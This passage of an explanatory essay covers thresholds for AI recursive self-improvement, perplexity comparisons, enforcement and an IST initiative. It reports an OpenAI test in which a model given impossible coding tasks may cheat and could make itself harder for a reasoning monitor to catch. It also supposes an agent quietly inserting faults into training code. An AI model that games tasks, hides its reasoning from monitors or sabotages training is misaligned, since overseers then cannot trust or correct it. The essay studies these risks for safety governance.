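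Comparing perplexity across companies is hard, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with 600 bits of total uncertainty. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 5.3, while the other divides it into 200 and has a perplexity of 8. An auditor could correct for this by measuring bits per character on the same private text. Correcting for skills a model gains in later training is harder, because its perplexity may not reflect them.

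Monitorability bears more directly on the danger, since a developer that can see what its models are doing has a better chance of stopping them. It is also getting worse, as OpenAI found when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model might manipulate this measurement too. OpenAI gave Astra impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and checked how often a monitor noticed cheating in its reasoning. When asked, Astra could make itself harder to monitor, but not easier. This is only partly reassuring, because a model wouldn't need to make itself easier to monitor in a test if it could behave normally there and hide its reasoning elsewhere.

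A shared rule would also need someone to enforce it. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that Pachocki thinks voluntary frameworks may have to become mandatory standards, perhaps with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved. According to Business Today, OpenAI has also called for international standards that define high-quality evidence. Even if companies kept different thresholds, such a definition could usefully settle whether a developer may clear a model on a score that is only a lower bound.

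The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit organisation in the United States, has started a project on thresholds with a grant of $875,000. At the launch, IST noted that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, IST plans to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify thresholds that people can act on, and to work out who should respond, and how, when a system reaches one.

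In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish ordinary AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of a system need stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model can be much more dangerous with more access. An agent that can only read the logs of the engineer's training run could point out the restart bug, while one that can also change the training code and start new runs could fix it, or introduce a fault that nobody notices.

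Thresholds of this kind would be hard to apply. A broad definition of self-improvement would include even an agent making the four-line fix, because the fix would improve the next model. A narrow definition might require the agent to choose the research direction too, which would exclude an agent that did nearly everything else. Companies can also change an agent's permissions in an afternoon, without training or releasing a new model, so a threshold based on access would need continuous checks inside the company. IST would depend on developers or governments to carry out those checks.
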